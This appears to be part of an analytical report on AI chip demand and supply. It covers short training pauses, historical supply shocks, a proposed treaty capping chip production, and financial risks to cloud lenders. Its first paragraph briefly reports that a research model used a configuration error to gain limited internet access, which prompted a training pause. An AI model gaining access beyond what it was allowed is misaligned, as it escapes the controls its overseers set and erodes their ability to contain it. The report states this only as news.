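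OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the pause also covered the company's internal use of those models.

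The main measures of chip demand kept rising:

| Measure | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and capacity | $279 billion | $390 billion |
| TSMC's forecast of its 2026 revenue growth | slightly over 40% | 44% |
| TSMC's 2026 capital budget | $60–64 billion | $60–64 billion |

The Nvidia figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the TSMC figures come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

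Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies also rose by 23% in the quarter to 25 October, to $60.1 billion, but customers had ordered most of those chips before the pauses. Nvidia's purchase commitments are stronger evidence, because they reflect what it expects to sell over the next few years. The company also raised its growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from about 70% to 75%.

Rents did not collapse either. An index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The April contract price was lower, at about $2.40, although the two figures come from different sources. In the last week of November, rental prices rose for the B200, H100 and H200 but fell 5.7% for the newer B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*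 (2026).

Investors were more worried than chip buyers. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that Asian chip shares fell sharply in mid-October amid calls to slow AI development, doubts about financing and fears of higher interest rates. TSMC replied that it saw no sign of weaker demand, even after checking its customers' finances and power supplies, and that it expected an even tighter market in 2027. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, but Mint reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, publicly asked TSMC for more wafers at the Arizona ceremony.

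The pauses therefore had no visible effect on orders, rents or capital spending. But they were short, and some demand may have grown less than it would have without them. An eToro analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) warned that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the largest buyers slowed their spending because laboratories were developing fewer new models.

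### Why a pause frees chips for other work

A company that rents chips usually owes the rent whether or not it uses them. If it stops one training run, it can use the chips to serve more customers or run other experiments, or sublet them. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to replace with customer work, because much of the computing goes to generating answers, just as it does when serving customers.

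The pauses were also small compared with world supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million of the roughly 16 million H100e then running, or 11%. If half its compute had stood completely idle for 11 days, the world would have lost:

0.11 × 0.5 × 11 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.17% of a year's compute

A longer pause would make more difference. If it permanently removed a share x of demand, while the rest kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, demand would return to its old level after:

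ln(1 ÷ (1 − x)) ÷ ln 2.5 years

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used less than a quarter of the compute running at the end of 2025. If all three permanently gave up half of theirs, the total would fall by about 12%, and growth elsewhere would make up for it in less than two months.

This calculation may understate the effect of a long pause. Companies order chips partly because they expect future models to attract more customers. If they stopped expecting better models, growth would slow, and they could cancel far more orders than expected based on the chips used for training alone.

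### Nvidia's H20 after April 2025

The US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip cancelled orders almost immediately. In the quarter when the rule took effect, Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold inventory and for parts and capacity it had agreed to buy. It had first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but found other uses for some of the materials. Chips that have been written down can still be sold. Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that it still had 600,000 to 700,000 in stock.

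The manufacturing capacity was harder to recover. According to The Information, Nvidia had cancelled its reserved H20 capacity at TSMC. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July 2025 that TSMC had moved the production lines to other products and that making new H20s could take nine months. The later stages of production normally take about four months, so much of the delay probably came from having to find capacity again.

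In July, about three months after imposing the licence requirement, the US government told Nvidia it would allow H20 sales again, and it began granting licences in August. Nvidia could have sold its existing stock immediately, and it reportedly ordered another 300,000 chips from TSMC. But Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying H20s, and in August Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on them. Its H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

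The nine-month figure remains an estimate because production never fully resumed. The case also shows that permission to sell may not restore demand. In November 2026, Nvidia still left Chinese data-centre chips out of its sales forecast.

The H20s already in China remained useful. In October 2026, a server with eight of them rented for 43,000 yuan a month, about half the 88,000 yuan one buyer offered for an H100 server, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed but more memory.

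### Car chips from 2020 to 2023

American car sales fell by almost half in April 2020, and carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a long slump. Sales had mostly recovered by September, but by then chipmakers had given the freed capacity to makers of PCs, game consoles and other electronics, whose sales rose during the lockdowns.

Carmakers had little influence at the foundries. Car chips made up only about 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2020, and many were made on older production lines that foundries had little reason to expand. When carmakers ordered again, they had to wait behind customers who had already placed orders.

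TSMC said it would make about 60% more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020, and about 30% more than in 2019. These figures imply that output in 2020 was about a fifth below 2019 (1.3 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.81). This fairly modest cut left a shortage that a 60% increase could not quickly end. The fire at Renesas' Naka plant and a winter storm that closed factories in Texas made the shortage worse.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives the loss for 2021 as about 11 million vehicles and $210 billion. The two numbers probably come from different estimates, because the consultancy AlixPartners based its September 2021 forecast of a $210 billion loss on 7.7 million vehicles.

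Toyota avoided large production cuts until the second half of 2021, longer than most other carmakers. After the 2011 earthquake, it had asked its suppliers to keep two to six months' worth of chips.

Carmakers and their suppliers then built up stocks, and many signed contracts they could not cancel. By the end of 2023 they had too many of some chips. Mobileye, which makes chips for driver-assistance systems, estimated that its customers held 6 to 7 million more than they needed. It had sold about 37 million that year, so the excess equaled roughly two months of sales. As customers used up their stocks, Mobileye's revenue in the first quarter of 2024 fell to about half what it had been a year earlier.

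AI chip buyers could make the same mistake in a short panic. A small cloud company that cancelled its order during a shortage would free a place in the queue that Google or Microsoft could take, so total output might not fall. But the small company could wait a long time for a new place once confidence returned.

### Nuclear construction after Three Mile Island

Judging by order figures from the US Energy Information Administration, most of the damage to American nuclear construction happened before the Three Mile Island accident, which people often blame for its collapse. A reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down on 28 March 1979.

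| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | 60 |

Utilities cancelled an average of about nine reactors a year from 1974 to 1978 and ten a year from 1979 to 1984. Fewer plants were unfinished in the later period, so each was more likely to be cancelled after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident than before it. But the early 1980s also had a recession and very high interest rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the higher risk was due to the accident.

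Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until 1973, then slowed to roughly 3%. A utility planning for 7% growth would nearly double its capacity in ten years, but with 3% growth it needs only 34% more. Even though demand is still growing, almost two-thirds of the planned expansion becomes unnecessary.

Costs had also been rising for years. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) examined American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Construction costs, excluding interest, rose from $600–900 per kilowatt for the earliest to $1,800–2,500 for the latest, in 2010 dollars.

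The accident led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop issuing new operating licences for about a year, then to require expensive changes to plants under construction. Those plants eventually cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt, although some of the increase in cost continued the earlier trend.

Even so, the number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many of the plants they had already started. The effect on the supply industry lasted much longer. When a utility in Georgia built two new reactors at its Vogtle site, the reactor vessels came from South Korea. The project finished in 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost.

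Reopening a closed plant is easier. In September 2024, the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which closed in 2019, announced plans to reopen it by 2028 for about $1.6 billion and sell the power to Microsoft.

AI chips could follow the same pattern as nuclear power. If demand for compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 2.5, the compute that had to be added in a year would fall from 1.5 times the installed base to 0.5 times. Chip factories would lose two-thirds of the orders they expected, even though the use of AI would still be growing by half each year.

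### A treaty to limit chip production

Some AI safety researchers want governments to restrict production deliberately. The most detailed proposal is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

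Under one draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power would have to be in a monitored site.

Inspectors would also follow new chips through every stage, from making the processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to packaging and installation. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. The coalition's governing council could cap yearly production so that countries could replace old chips and expand modestly, but not build up a reserve for a sudden violation.

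Capping the supply of new chips near the level needed for replacements would almost halt it. If 2–9% of chips failed each year, owners of a stock of 53 million H100e would need to replace only about 1 to 5 million a year, or 3–14% of the additions projected for 2026. If they replaced every chip after six years, they would eventually need about 9 million a year, or 27% of those additions.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would control chip factories more strictly than chips. Sales of chips between members would normally be approved, while sales of chipmaking machines would require the whole council to agree. Their reason is that chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. A country that left the treaty with 10 million chips and no factory would still have at most 10 million five years later, while a country that left with a factory making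 10 million a year would have 50 million.

Factories matter less than existing chips in the first weeks after a country leaves the treaty. About 90,000 H100e were added on an average day in 2026, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in roughly three hours at the treaty's assumed speed. Controlling new production would therefore do little unless inspectors also found the chips that already exist. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to declare those chips and move them to monitored sites.

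The treaty could go further and ban all new AI chips or dismantle the supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to develop superintelligence, which would give others time to intervene. They left these measures out because they think monitoring is feasible and the extra safety may not justify losing useful chips.

### Could governments enforce it?

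*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that so few companies supply advanced wafers, HBM, packaging and EUV machines that production could be halted if necessary. It says secret factories for leading AI chips are infeasible today because they would be too large and complex. Hidden data centres would be a more serious weakness, and countries or criminals could also steal chips in transit.

A complete shutdown is the simplest limit to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has stopped. A fab that continues to make phone chips needs closer inspection. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their HBM and specialised circuits, though companies could change their designs.

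Monitoring can reveal a violation without preventing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that shared export controls may not hold if a member later decides to break the agreement. A country with its own chip factories could expel the inspectors and restart those factories. Other members would then have to use sanctions or force, or accept the violation.

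Better software would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. To stay equally strict, the limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years. They would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms and chip design, though these restrictions would be harder to enforce than a limit on factories.

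The economic cost would be very large. Nvidia alone had revenue of almost $116 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and a production cap would leave it still committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of parts and capacity. Phone and computer makers would probably benefit at first from cheaper wafers and memory. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets and give up useful AI, but consider this better than a race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is very small would disagree.

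AI progress could also speed up sharply when a halt ends. Suppose governments stopped production for three years but kept the factories ready. Companies could soon make chips at the old rate again, and if software had continued to improve threefold each year, each chip would do 27 times as much useful training as before the halt. Developers might then make progress in months that would otherwise have taken several years.

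Dismantling the factories would slow that rush but give an advantage to whichever country rebuilt first. The treaty's production cap is a partial solution because governments could raise it gradually, though they would have to resist companies and countries that wanted to return to full production immediately.

### How a loss of confidence could cancel capacity

Financial trouble can reduce supply even if there is no ban and AI use does not fall. The most exposed companies are the smaller cloud firms that borrow to buy chips and repay the loans with income from renting out the chips.

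Suppose such a company borrows $8 billion at 10% interest to buy $10 billion of servers and repays the loan over five years. Its payments are about $2.1 billion a year. If rent brings in $3.5 billion a year and running costs are $1 billion, it has $2.5 billion left for the loan payments. If rents fall by more than about 11%, it no longer has enough to make them.

The servers would still work after a default. Lenders could sell them or rent them out cheaply, which would push rents down further and put the next company at risk of default. The number of installed servers would stay the same, while orders for new chips would fall.

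In October 2026 investors sold shares in companies of this kind, including CoreWeave and Nebius, even as rents rose. But credit was still available. That month Elon Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable.

Nvidia has taken on some of its customers' risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion of obligations. The largest part, $105 billion, supports a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. Under another $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies, Nvidia gets a share of rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

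Nvidia's largest obligation is to its suppliers. It has promised to spend $390 billion on parts and capacity, including $203 billion in the year to January 2028, or about $51 billion a quarter. The goods it sold in the latest quarter cost about $29 billion to produce. If sales stayed at that level, Nvidia would be committed to buying about $86 billion more than it needed that year, roughly 19 times the H20 charge. It could resell some of the excess or negotiate delays.

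Nvidia could probably survive such a loss, since its net income in that quarter alone was $65 billion. But it might stop making new commitments, which would give memory, board and packaging companies less reason to expand. If Nvidia also had to cover its customers' debts, that could hurt suppliers too, because it would have less money for the prepayments it has said it may offer them.

Binding contracts and prepayments make a sudden collapse less likely. A supplier that has been paid in advance can finish a factory even if its customer's share price falls. But the contracts can also keep chips arriving after demand has weakened, as happened with car chips. This can make the later fall in orders steeper.

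*Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) found some evidence that financial stress spreads through the chip industry with a delay. The study trained a forecasting model on a network of 15,186 companies and tested it on 116 chip firms. The model's advantage in predicting profits was larger two quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which fits a delayed effect. But the tests covered only mid-2023 to the end of 2024, when the AI industry was booming, so they provide little evidence about a crash.

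The effect on capacity would appear much later. TSMC spent less on new factories in 2023 and 2024, which contributed to the wafer shortage of 2026. If a financial crisis in 2027 led the company to postpone new factories, chips might be plentiful during the slump but run short around 2030.
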